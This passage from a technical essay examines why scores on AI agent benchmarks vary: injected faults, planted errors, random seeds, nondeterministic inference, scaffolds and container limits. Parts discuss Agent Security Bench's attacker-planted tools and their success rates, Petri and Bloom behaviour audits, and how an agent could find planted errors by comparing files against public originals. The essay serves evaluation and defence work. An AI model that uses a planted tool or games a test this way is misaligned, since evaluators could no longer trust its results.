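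Mazumder and Lia used only ten scenarios per kind and wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves, so they advise readers to treat the weakness on those scenarios as a hypothesis. Whether or not that weakness is real, any overall score on injected faults is a weighted average, and the evaluator chooses the weights.

### Fault schedules

A fault schedule specifies which fault occurs at which step of which run. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) covers scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and varies the number of attempts, the wording of the task and the rate of faults. Before each tool call, its code draws a random number to determine whether a fault occurs and of what kind. If the fault is a time-out, the agent gets an error message and the tool does not run. If it is outdated data, the tool runs and the code alters its reply.

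Gupta prints the settings for each level of difficulty, which differ in both the rate and the mix of faults. At the lightest level, 7.5% of calls fail, and the faults are time-outs (40% of the total), slow replies and empty replies. At the heaviest, 27.5% of calls fail, time-outs make up only 15% of the faults, and new kinds appear, such as changed data formats and lasting rate limits. An agent that did worse at the heaviest level might be struggling with the number of faults or with the new kinds.

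The experiments used only a baseline without faults and the middle level, at which 17.5% of calls fail. When Gupta tested one kind of fault at a time at that level, agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with time-outs and 93.75% with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but each figure comes from 80 runs, so the difference is only four runs and could be due to chance. The paper contains no random seeds or link to code, so readers can build a similar test from the printed settings but cannot recreate the same faults.

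A deterministic schedule avoids this problem. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) compares five ways for a scaffold to handle failures. Each method had 1,800 simulated runs across 100 tasks, without a live language model. The code computes each possible fault from the task's identifier, the method, the trial's seed, the recovery attempt, the step and the fault rate, so rerunning it produces the same faults.

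These details affect what the test measures. Since the recovery attempt is one of the inputs, a repeated call seems to get a new draw, and at a fault rate of 20% it has an 80% chance of going through. This favours methods that simply try again. The rate also applies to each step rather than to each task. At a rate of 30%, a task with one eligible tool call has a 30% chance of meeting a fault, and a task with five has a chance of:

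$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^5 \approx 83\%$$

The method is also one of the inputs, which is odd because Babu and Agrawal state that all methods faced matched faults. If the method's name changes the draw, two methods can face different faults at the same step of the same task. With 1,800 runs per method, that is unlikely to explain why their own method succeeded in 98.8% of runs and plain retrying in 94.5%, but it could explain the 0.7-point gap between plain retrying and replanning from the start. The description alone doesn't settle whether the faults matched, but a list of the faults each method faced would.

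### Why identical faults can test different things

Even when the fault and its schedule are specified exactly, two agents may take different tests, because each agent decides what to look up. He et al. studied this in 1,191 runs with injected faults. Their five agent configurations used two DeepSeek models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

Two of the four fault types leave evidence of the error in the same record, so the agent sees it immediately. One moves a reservation's return date to before the outbound flight. It misled the agents in all 149 runs of the main analysis, which counts one run per agent and case. The other gives the wrong payment type for a reservation but leaves the correct payment identifier in place, and it misled the agents in 89 of 150 runs.

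For the other two types, whether the agent sees evidence of the error may depend on what it does. One type replaces the option a customer ordered, such as a size or colour, with another, and the agent may have to check the product list to notice. The other is the false success message from the flight example, which the agent can detect only by looking up the reservation again.

The false success message misled agents in 101 of 141 runs (72%), but the agent relied on the message after seeing evidence against it in only 17 of those runs. In 57, the agent never saw any contrary evidence, and in the other 27 it saw the evidence only after it had already relied on the message. The 72% figure therefore doesn't show that agents tend to trust a tool even when the evidence is against it.

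The agents also differed greatly in when they saw the evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna saw it in time in all 29 of its runs, and the fault misled it only once. DeepSeek V4 Pro never checked in its 30 runs, so it never saw the evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra saw it too late in 20 of 25 runs, because it checked only after acting on the false message. The fault misled DeepSeek and Terra in every run, so they have the same score, but a developer would need to correct a different habit in each.

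Even with the same agent and case, the timing of the evidence changed category between runs in 11 of the 89 combinations that were repeated. Changing the interface had a larger effect. When He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to look up the reservation again, the number of runs in which the agent saw the evidence in time fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number of misled runs rose from 76 to all 115. An evaluator who publishes the fault but not the wording of the tools therefore leaves out something that can decide the result.

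Recovery also needs a definition. In 14 of the 17 runs where the agent saw the evidence first and still relied on the message, it kept the false claim to the end. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, the agent had dropped the claim by the end. An evaluator who scores only the agent's final position would rate the late group much higher, even though the agent may have told the customer something false before dropping the claim.

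He and colleagues recommend that evaluators state how many runs support each claim. Their paper does this, but it does not link to the cases or rollouts, so readers cannot check how they classified the 44 runs.

### Errors planted in papers and programs

Evaluators also plant errors in documents and code. A language model often writes the errors and a filter keeps some of them, so the filter is part of the test.

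In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models find mistakes in scientific papers. They took 623 papers from ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, and had a model list each paper's main claims. For each claim, the model rewrote one or more passages so that the claim no longer held. The researchers then used a fresh copy of the same model to discard errors it rated too easy, search the altered papers for the rest, and discard any it found.

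Xi and colleagues ran this procedure separately with two models. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated 4,025 errors, of which 39% survived the filters, and GPT-5 generated 9,154, of which 7% survived. Xi and colleagues then dropped the altered papers that would not compile and kept one error per paper from each model's set, which left 713 altered papers. People checked a sample of 58 errors and judged 57 to be genuine.

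Each of the five models tested could name up to ten suspicious passages and succeeded if any of them matched the planted error. GPT-5 scored highest, at 39.1%. When only its top three passages counted, it scored 19.2%.

GPT-5's 39.1% is again a weighted average of two scores, 44.0% on the errors that Gemini had written and 30.9% on its own. It did worse on its own errors partly because the filter had kept only those it had already missed once. But the other four models also did worse on GPT-5's errors, so these were probably harder in general. The set contains 448 papers with Gemini's errors and 265 with GPT-5's, and an equal split would have given GPT-5 about 37.5%. Removing the filter would probably have had a much larger effect, because many of the discarded errors were ones that the model had found itself. Without information about the rejected errors, a reader can't tell whether 39.1%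 reflects how hard it is to find mistakes in papers or how strict the filter was.

Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) used a looser filter in *Tricky²*. They had GPT-5 and a smaller open model from OpenAI each add one bug to programs written for coding contests, which produced 8,808 altered programs. They checked that the altered programs had no syntax or compilation errors, but not that each new bug changed what the program did. If a bug has no effect, an agent that correctly reports no new fault is marked wrong.

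Many of these programs had a human programmer's bug before a fault was planted in them. This matters because, in a small trial, a model repaired some C++ programs that had either a human bug or a planted one, but none that had both.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) relied more on people. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the artificial language Lojban. For the mathematics and science set, GPT-4 planted errors in worked solutions, and the researchers reviewed each one by hand. They kept 95 of the 187 solutions and rejected the rest because the original was wrong or too brief to verify, or because the planted error was unsuitable.

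For the programming set, GPT-4 added subtle bugs to correct programs. Recchia and colleagues kept only bugs that made a program fail its tests, then chose 325 that GPT-4 missed on rechecking the program. They added 325 correct programs as controls. Two programmers reviewed each program, and 648 of the 650 remained in the final set.

The controls are important because a model that labels every program faulty finds all the bugs but is right about only half of this set. In FLAWS, every paper has a planted error, and a model is not penalized for naming nine sound passages along with the faulty one. A FLAWS score therefore doesn't measure how often the model would raise a false alarm about a sound paper.

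All three groups released their data and code, but the contents differ.

| | Xi and colleagues, papers | Granger and colleagues, programs | Recchia and colleagues, programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the errors | Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 | GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model | GPT-4 |
| Check that the error is real | Review by the same model; people checked a sample | Syntax and compilation only | A failed test and two programmers |
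| Selection for difficulty | Errors that the model missed | None | Bugs that the model missed |
| Error-free controls | None | Corrected versions of some programs | About half the set |

Granger and colleagues also released their prompt template and logs, but GPT-5 ran without a fixed seed, so anyone who reused the prompt would get different bugs. A published prompt helps readers understand how the errors came about, but it cannot replace the altered files.

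### What a reader can conclude when the faults are private

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, reports detailed results on planted faults but released only the manuscript, and access to the code and records requires the author's permission. The study tests software that protects an agent's tool calls against crashes, lost replies and tampering, with 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems. In one experiment, Xu altered stored records, and the full version of the software detected all 89 confirmed alterations, while a version without cryptographic seals detected none.

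If Xu's account is accurate, the seals caused the difference in results on these 89 alterations, whatever they were, because both versions faced the same ones. The results are much weaker evidence of how the software would handle other tampering. If the 89 were a random sample of everything an intruder might try, a perfect result would put the true detection rate above roughly 96%. But a reader cannot tell whether Xu made 89 different alterations or repeated a few simple ones, and all the trials reuse the same 24 cases.

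When two agents are tested on the same unpublished faults, the difference between their detection rates is informative, but only for that mix of faults. A single detection rate on unpublished faults means little, and comparing it with a rate from another study is close to meaningless.

In Xu's first round, 500 trials on each system were meant to include a lost or delayed reply, but no record proved that this had happened. Xu counted these trials as unknown and ran a new set with added receipts. In the new set, simpler versions of the software repeated an action in 66 of 100 trials, and the full version in none. Counting the unconfirmed trials as successes would have made every version look better, and an outsider could not have noticed without the records.

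### The case for withholding, and its limits

Evaluators have a good reason to keep planted errors private, because anyone with the clean original can find them without any insight. The papers in FLAWS are on the web, so an agent with a browser could download the published version, compare it with the altered one and report the passage that differs. The same method works on programs from public contests and on tau-bench's database, where the correct return date of every reservation is public. Xi and colleagues chose recent papers so that models were less likely to have memorised them, but this protection weakens as developers train new models on newer text.

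Even if the evaluator withholds the answer key, an agent can find the planted errors by comparing the altered paper it is given with the public original. To prevent this, the evaluator has to cut off the agent's web access or start from unpublished originals. Withholding the altered files and the key does keep developers from training on the files and agents from finding the answers online.

An evaluator can publish much of what readers need without revealing any individual error. This includes the kinds of fault, their proportions and rates, the prompt, the filter, the number of rejected candidates and the results for each kind. Readers can use the results for each kind to recalculate the score for the mix of faults they expect in their own work, as in the AgentCheck example. The evaluator can publish the exact faults once testing is over, or publish the generator earlier and keep its seed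 secret until then.

### What to release

For others to check a score on planted faults in full, they need:

- The clean original of each tool response, paper or program, so that they can confirm that it was sound before the change.
- The exact change, in a form that a program can apply to the original.
- The location, meaning the tool and call or the passage, and for a fault in a tool also how long it lasts.
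- The generator that produced the errors, including the model's version, its settings and the full prompt.
- The rejected candidates, with the reason for each rejection, so that others can see how far the filter raised the difficulty.
- Error-free controls, with the agent's results on them, to reveal false alarms.
- The fault schedule for every run, along with a record of which faults reached the agent.

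A published fault schedule needs an accompanying record of the faults the agent encountered, because the schedule lists only the faults the evaluator planned. If an agent never calls the broken tool, it doesn't encounter the fault, but a reader with only the schedule might conclude that the agent withstood it.

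## Random seeds: what they fix and what still varies between runs

Computers usually calculate random numbers by starting from one number, the random seed, and repeatedly applying a fixed rule. The results look random, but the same seed always gives the same sequence. An evaluator who publishes the seed can therefore let another team repeat thousands of random choices, such as when each fault in a fault schedule occurs.

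Seeds can also control which tasks an agent gets and what its environment contains. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) tests web agents on ten imitation websites. Its task generator takes a template, such as adding a bag to a shopping cart, and draws random conditions on price and rating. It then stocks the shop so that exactly one bag meets them all. It can also add decoys that look like the right bag in the search results and show their differences only on their own pages. Another draw would give other bags and perhaps a harder task, so reproducing the same tasks requires either the finished files or the generator and its seed.

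*MC-EvoBench* (2026), which tests agents in the video game Minecraft, uses separate seeds for the world and the agent. World seed 31 fixes where the agent starts and which resources are nearby. Agent seeds 5100 to 5104 control the agent's random choices over five runs. Every condition uses the same seeds, so no condition benefits from an easier world. But the five runs measure only how much results vary in world 31, and an agent that does well there could do badly in another world.

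Seeds can also control the random draws a language model uses when it writes. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a random draw picks one. In tau-bench, both the agent and the customer are language models, so both sides of the conversation are generated this way. Even with a fixed seed for the customer model, its replies can vary with what the agent says. If the agent opens with a different question to the customer Mei Davis, the probabilities for her reply change, and the same draws can select a different answer.

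### A separate seed for each task, repetition and component

The simplest way to use a seed is to start one random number generator that the whole evaluation shares. Each component takes the next number whenever it needs one, so this works only if the components draw numbers in the same order every time. If one agent calls a randomly failing tool three times and another calls it four times, the fourth call takes a number that would have gone to the simulated customer, and every later draw shifts by one place. The two agents then face different tests, although they started from the same seed. The same happens if tasks run in parallel and finish in a different order, or if someone reruns only task 40.

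*The TELOS Collaboration Approach to Reproducibility and Open Science* (2025) describes the same problem in physics, where the steps of an analysis can run in any order. The solution is to give each step its own generator and compute the seed by hashing the name of the data. A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text.

MASEval's *Seeding for Reproducibility*, the guide to a software library for agent benchmarks, applies this method to agents:

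1. The evaluator chooses one global seed.
2. For each component, the code joins the global seed, the task's name, the number of the repetition and the component's name.
3. The code hashes the result, by default with the standard function SHA-256, and turns part of the hash into a whole number.
4. The component uses that number as its own seed, and the code saves it in a log.

In short:

$$\text{seed} = H(\text{global seed},\ \text{task},\ \text{repetition},\ \text{component})$$

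With global seed 0, the agent in the first repetition of `task_1` gets the seed 778051139, and the environment gets 1348051591. Changing the global seed to 1 changes both. Since no seed depends on what ran before, task 40 gets the same seeds when run alone as in a full run, and adding a new tool leaves the other components' seeds unchanged.

The evaluator can also choose which components vary between repetitions. If the shop's and customer's seeds don't depend on the repetition number, they stay the same in all five attempts while the agent's seed changes. Any differences between attempts then come from the agent or from something the seeds don't control.

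Because this method derives seeds from names, renaming a task changes all its seeds. A global seed is therefore of little use without the exact names and the code that combines them. The seeds for faults and environments also must not depend on the name of the agent under test, or each agent gets a different test. This may have happened with Babu and Agrawal's recovery methods. MASEval includes the log of derived seeds in its results, and publishing that log lets others check the seeds directly.

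The hash function used to derive seeds also has to be stable. Python's built-in one is not, because by default its results change each time a program starts. *Energy Vision–Language–Action* (2026), a benchmark on managing home energy use, derived some of its seeds with this function, so two runs of its generator with identical settings can produce different data. The paper recommends using a stable hash function and recording `PYTHONHASHSEED`, the setting that makes the built-in function's results repeatable.

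### Seed instructions in Petri and Bloom

In Anthropic's open-source tools Petri and Bloom, "seed" refers to the input a test starts from, not a random seed. A seed instruction in Petri is a written starting point such as "Give the model a job in accounting, let it discover that its manager is committing fraud, and see what it does." A second model, the auditor, reads the instruction and invents the remaining details, such as the company's background. It also plays both the user and the tools, adapting to what the tested model does. A third model then judges the rollout. Bloom starts from a description of a behaviour, such as flattering the user, plus settings and optional examples. Models then devise the scenarios, run them and score the results.

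Publishing a seed instruction fixes the starting point, but the scenario may still differ between runs. In one run the auditor might plant a forged invoice in the first document, and in the next it might have a colleague hint at the fraud after ten messages. So two models tested with the same instruction may face scenarios of different difficulty. Adding a random seed for the auditor would not solve this, for the same reason that a random seed does not fix Mei Davis's words.

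Checking a particular score from Petri or Bloom therefore requires the saved rollouts, which are the only record of its scenarios. To repeat the procedure, a second team needs the seed instructions, the prompts, and the versions of the auditor and the judge. This is closer to a replication than to a rerun. If the second team finds the behaviour half as often, the tested model may have changed or the auditor may have written milder scenarios, and the team can tell which only by reading the rollouts.

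### Why the same request can get different answers

Most agents use models that run on a company's own servers, where a seed, if accepted at all, does not guarantee identical outputs. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* said that outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, the other settings and the system fingerprint all matched. The fingerprint identified the servers' configuration, which could change a few times a year. OpenAI's current reference page, *Create chat completion*, marks both the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated. It recommends another interface, Responses, for new projects, and a user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that Responses has no seed setting.

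Other companies offer no more certainty. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that answers can vary even when the seed and fingerprint match, and that longer outputs generally vary more, which is a problem for agents because they can write thousands of tokens per task. MASEval lists Anthropic's models as not accepting a seed. To reduce randomness, evaluators have often set the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable token, but this no longer works with some models. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting.

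Even at temperature 0, a model can answer the same request in different ways. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces this to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

The same request can produce different output at busy and quiet times because the server adds numbers in a different order. To save time, a server handles requests from several users together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the sums depends on the size of the batch. Changing the order of addition changes the rounding slightly, and if two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can decide which one ranks first. A common explanation was that the parts of a graphics processor finish,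 and so add their results, in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab shows that this is mostly wrong, since repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one processor gave exactly the same result each time.

The company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The researchers then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds.

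Evaluators who run open models on their own machines can now turn on similar modes in vLLM and SGLang, the two main open-source serving programs. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes its mode as a beta and lists the models its developers have checked. The mode runs on several generations of Nvidia processors and on some from AMD and Intel, whereas an earlier version of the page listed the Nvidia H100 or newer as a requirement. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a mode that also works above temperature 0, with a seed for each request. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. Both modes are off by default.

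SGLang's mode uses seed 42 unless the evaluator sets another. An evaluator who turns it on and repeats a task five times, forgetting to change the seed, could get five identical runs and wrongly conclude that the agent is perfectly consistent.

A deterministic mode is also worth testing on the machine that will run the evaluation. In *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tried the first version of vLLM's mode and found that the output of every small model they tested still depended on the batch. They did not test the model that vLLM's developers had used, so the mode may have worked as claimed for that model. An easy check is to send a few identical requests under light and heavy load and compare the outputs.

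### Seeds that nobody saved

Evaluators sometimes fix the model's seed and overlook others. *HarnessMinusMinus* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited the seeds behind a set of runs on GAIA2, a benchmark in which agents use simulated phone apps while messages and other events keep arriving. The model server had a fixed seed, but nobody had recorded Python's hash seed for 17 launches of the worker processes that ran the tasks, so an exact rerun is no longer possible. The paper adds that fixing the model server's seed does not guarantee the same sequence of tool calls. The environment also creates random identifiers for its records, and the timing of events varies. If a message arrives a moment later, the agent may already have taken its next step without reading it.

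The audit does not measure whether the lost hash seeds affected any scores, but an experiment on another benchmark shows that they could have. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, studied Agent Security Bench, which gives an agent its normal tools and one planted by an attacker. The harness stores the tools' names in a Python set, whose order depends on the hash seed. Python draws a new hash seed each time a program starts unless someone fixes it, so the agent sees the attacker's tool first in some runs and last in others.

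On a server set up to be deterministic, seven open-weight agents gave identical results on all 400 cases when the hash seed stayed the same. When it changed, Llama-3.1-8B's results differed on an average of 14.2% of the cases, and on 17.0% for the most different pair of seeds. The averages for the other six agents ranged from 2.3% to 9.5%. The hash seed changed the order of the tools, which accounted for all of these differences. In the 5,439 comparisons where two seeds produced the same order, the results were always the same.

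Many of the changes cancelled out, so the published scores would have shown little difference. Gemma-3-27B's results differed on 7.0% of cases between two seeds, but attacks succeeded in 8.2% of cases both times. The effect of a defence was less stable. Repeating the user's task after each tool result lowered Llama's rate of successful attacks by 4.5 percentage points in one pair of runs and by 1.8 in another, although only the hash seed had changed.

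Saving the hash seed makes an exact rerun possible, but the result still depends on an arbitrary number. Sorting the tools alphabetically doesn't help, because the benchmark's attacker tools have names that begin with capital letters, which computers sort before lowercase ones, so the attacker's tool always comes first. Attacks on Llama succeeded in 193 of 400 cases (48.2%) with the sorted list and in 118 (29.5%) with the reverse order. Bounite and Iklassov instead shuffle the tools separately for each case, using a published key, and average over several keys, which gives a success rate of 38.1%.

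Even when every seed is fixed, results can differ on other software or another server. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a seeded calculation whose results changed in about the fifteenth decimal place under an older version of Python than the package supports. Under a supported version, all six tables matched exactly. A difference that small is harmless in a table, but it can change which word a language model produces. Bounite and Iklassov found that two copies of the same server with identical settings gave different results on up to 116 of 397 cases, even though each copy's own results were always the same when repeated.

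Two runs can start from different states even when the records of their inputs match. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* examines a method that restores an environment by rerunning an agent's earlier commands. The method compares hashes of the task and the commands to confirm that two restored environments are the same. If one of the commands has a random effect, the environments differ even though the hashes match. Hashing the restored files and database would catch differences in them.

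### How far scores move between runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measures in the most detail how much this randomness affects scores. It covers twelve set-ups (three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures), each run ten times on SWE-bench Verified. The 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points mentioned earlier are the gaps between each set-up's best and worst runs. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical run is from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points.

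At temperature 0, standard deviations ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points across six set-ups. The paper's summary states that they exceeded 1.5 points, but that is true of only three of the six. Temperature 0 did not lower the standard deviation in any pairing of model and scaffold, and it made one agent much worse. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. An evaluator who chose temperature 0 for reproducibility would have understated the agent's score in normal use by eleven points, and the score would still have varied between runs.

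At temperature 0, half of the pairs of DeepSWE-preview runs in that scaffold had diverged by about the 56th token. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B on a Django task shared their first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first searched a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

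A score can look much steadier than the results behind it. Bounite and Iklassov derive a formula that connects the two. If a share d of the N tasks changes result between two runs, and the tasks vary independently, the standard deviation of the score is:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{d}{2N}}$$

If scores on a 500-task set have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, about 112 tasks (22.5%) would change from solved to unsolved or back between two runs, while the score would usually move by only a point or two.

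By this formula, *SWE-agent* (2024), the paper on one of the first scaffolds for SWE-bench, probably underestimated how much scores vary between runs. It reports six runs with GPT-4 on a 300-task version of the benchmark. The scores ranged from 17.3% to 18.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points, and the paper concludes that variation in average performance is relatively low. But the agent solved 17.9% of tasks on a single attempt and 23.9% given two attempts, which means that about 12% of tasks changed result between two runs. The formula then gives a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the six scores probably fell unusually close together by chance.

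### How many runs a comparison needs

When an evaluator runs each of two agents n times and compares their averages, the standard deviation of the difference is:

$$\sigma_{\text{diff}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With σ at 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Averaging five runs of each agent reduces it to 0.95 points. The table shows how often two equally good agents would appear to differ by two points or more, and how large a gap must be to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

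| Runs of each agent | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance that equal agents differ by 2 points or more | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 points | 35% | 4.2 points |
| 3 | 1.2 points | 10% | 2.4 points |
| 5 | 0.95 points | 4% | 1.9 points |
| 10 | 0.67 points | 0.3% | 1.3 points |

A developer who reruns an agent once without changing anything important thus has about a one-in-six chance of seeing an improvement of two points or more. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, an evaluator needs nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point improvement, and 36 runs for a one-point improvement. More runs do not reduce the sampling error that comes from the choice of tasks.

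Small task sets need more runs. *Agentic Performance at the Edge* (Wang and Woisetschläger, 2026) tested small open models on 60 IT operations problems, using three random seeds per model, and reported averages with standard deviations. This is better than common practice, but if a fifth of the tasks changed result from one run to the next, a single score would have a standard deviation of about four percentage points. Even with three runs each, two models would then have to differ by about 6.5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

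Readers cannot tell from a published seed how many other seeds the evaluator tried. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs averages 2.3 points above the agent's true level, and anyone who repeated that run with its published seed on a deterministic server would get the same inflated score. Evaluators can avoid the suspicion that they picked the best seed by choosing the seeds before the first run, as a plain sequence such as 5100 to 5104, and publishing the score for each one.

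Publishing the seeds, the code that derives them and the software versions lets another team reproduce the test, but reproducing the score also requires both teams to run the agent repeatedly. If the first team ran it once and the second runs it five times, the second team's average can differ from the published score by 3.2 points through chance alone. If both ran it five times, a gap of more than 1.9 points is a reason to look for a difference in the model, the harness or the machines.

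## Harness code and the machines it runs on

In 2023 Meta's language model LLaMA-65B led Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, but its score there on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test covering 57 subjects, was far below the one in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes running the same model on the same questions with three sets of evaluation code. LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% with the original MMLU code, 63.7% with Stanford's HELM, and 48.8% with the EleutherAI harness, which the ranking used.

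The three programs differed in what they counted as the model's answer. The original MMLU code chose the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D. HELM took the most probable next token from the model's whole vocabulary, so a model got no point if some other word was more probable than the correct letter. The EleutherAI harness compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, letter and text together. The prompts also differed slightly, for instance in whether they named the subject. The ranking of the models depended on the code. Falcon-40B beat LLaMA-65B by 3.9 points with the EleutherAI harness and lost to it by 6.6 points with HELM.

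The version of the code mattered too. A user's post, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, reported that the ranking used an old version of the EleutherAI harness that split text into tokens incorrectly for LLaMA models, and that a later version would raise their scores by about five points on average. Hugging Face's article gives commit hashes for HELM and the EleutherAI harness, each identifying one exact state of the program's files.

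### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

Writing the code for an agent evaluation involves many more decisions than writing the code for a multiple-choice test. Epoch AI's SWE-bench page documents one set-up in unusual detail. The prompt includes the bug report, the available tools, the token budget and a warning not to change the tests. The agent can run shell commands and has two tools for editing files. After each turn, the scaffold shows it how many tokens remain. Once it has used 2 million new tokens, or re-read 20 million from a cache, it must submit whatever it has. The harness blocks network access and deletes the later part of the project's history, which contains the real fix.

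*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the SWE-agent scaffold, which shows a file 100 lines at a time and checks each edit for errors. DeepSeek R1-0528 solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with this scaffold, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with another scaffold, Agentless. Other settings may have differed between the two tests, but Brand and Denain also noticed that some models often failed tasks because they didn't call SWE-agent's tools correctly.

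Newer models' scores also depend on the scaffold. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, switching scaffolds changes scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Moonshot's open model Kimi K2 Thinking.

A scaffold's effect on scores can be large enough to hide what a developer wants to measure. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested six differently trained versions of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, in four coding scaffolds (which they call harnesses). Averaged over the scaffolds, the best version solved 0.91 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified than the worst. Averaged over the versions, the solve rate was 2.14% in the Aider scaffold and 9.27% in OpenHands, a gap almost eight times as large. These rates are too low to show how a strong model would behave. But a developer who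 retrained this model and changed its scaffold at the same time could easily credit the training with a gain that came from the scaffold.

An evaluator can run every model in the same plain scaffold, which makes the models easier to compare, or run each model in the best product built for it, such as Claude Code, which better shows what the model can do. Epoch AI warns that adapting the scaffold to each model risks tuning it to the benchmark. Both approaches are reasonable, but their scores aren't comparable with each other.

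On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits, and scores on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly. Because all three changed at once, outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise came from the scaffold. Epoch AI labelled the new set-up version 2.0.0, retested the most important models and removed older results from the default graph.

### The company that serves the model

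Several companies may offer the same open model. Epoch AI tested some of these models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, changing only the provider, and found differences for every model. Some providers returned empty or shortened answers, and some had a lower output limit than they advertised. Others rejected requests because they had received too many. When Epoch AI reached Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, the reasoning effort setting for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS did not get through, so all three levels gave the same performance.

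The harness determines how much such failures lower a score. In this experiment, Epoch AI retried a failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong. For its regular results, it normally makes sure no errors remain before publishing a score. A provider that often rejects requests would therefore score badly in this experiment but might look normal in Epoch AI's regular results.

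Providers made noticeably more mistakes with the recent GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3. A new open model's first scores are therefore the most likely to contain a provider's errors, and they also get the most attention.

The interface affects scores even when the developer serves its own model. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one that most services support. OpenAI reported a gain of up to three points on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Both companies have an interest in promoting their own interfaces, but 23 points is larger than any scaffold effect Epoch AI found for GPT-5 or Kimi.

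### Containers, memory and time limits

A published container image lets another team start each task from the same files. The recipe for building the image is a weaker substitute, because running it a year later can install newer packages. As with task files, a hash identifies the image's exact contents, unlike a name.

The image does not determine how much memory the container gets. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) began when the company's own Terminal-Bench 2.0 results did not match the public leaderboard. Infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the agent's ability, were causing as many as 6% of tasks to fail.

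Anthropic followed the benchmark's recommended memory for each task but enforced it more strictly than the leaderboard did. Container software has one setting for the guaranteed memory, which it reserves in advance, and another for the hard limit, above which it kills the container. Anthropic set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike above that amount could end a run. The leaderboard's provider tolerated such spikes.

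Anthropic then ran one Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limits. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with strictly enforced ones (p < 0.01).

Raising the limit to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score moved by less than two points, which could be chance (p = 0.40). Most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. When the limit was then removed, infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost four. Fewer crashes can explain at most 1.6 points of that gain, so the rest must have come from agents solving tasks that they had previously failed without crashing.

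In the task `bn-fit-modify`, which involves fitting a statistical model, some agents start by installing a large collection of data science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out before the agent has written any of its solution. Other agents write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library and need much less memory. A tight limit therefore favours agents that use less memory over those that rely on heavy tools.

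Anthropic recommends that benchmark developers publish both the guaranteed amount of computing resources and the hard limit, and set them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain. It also advises being sceptical of leaderboard leads of less than three points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations.

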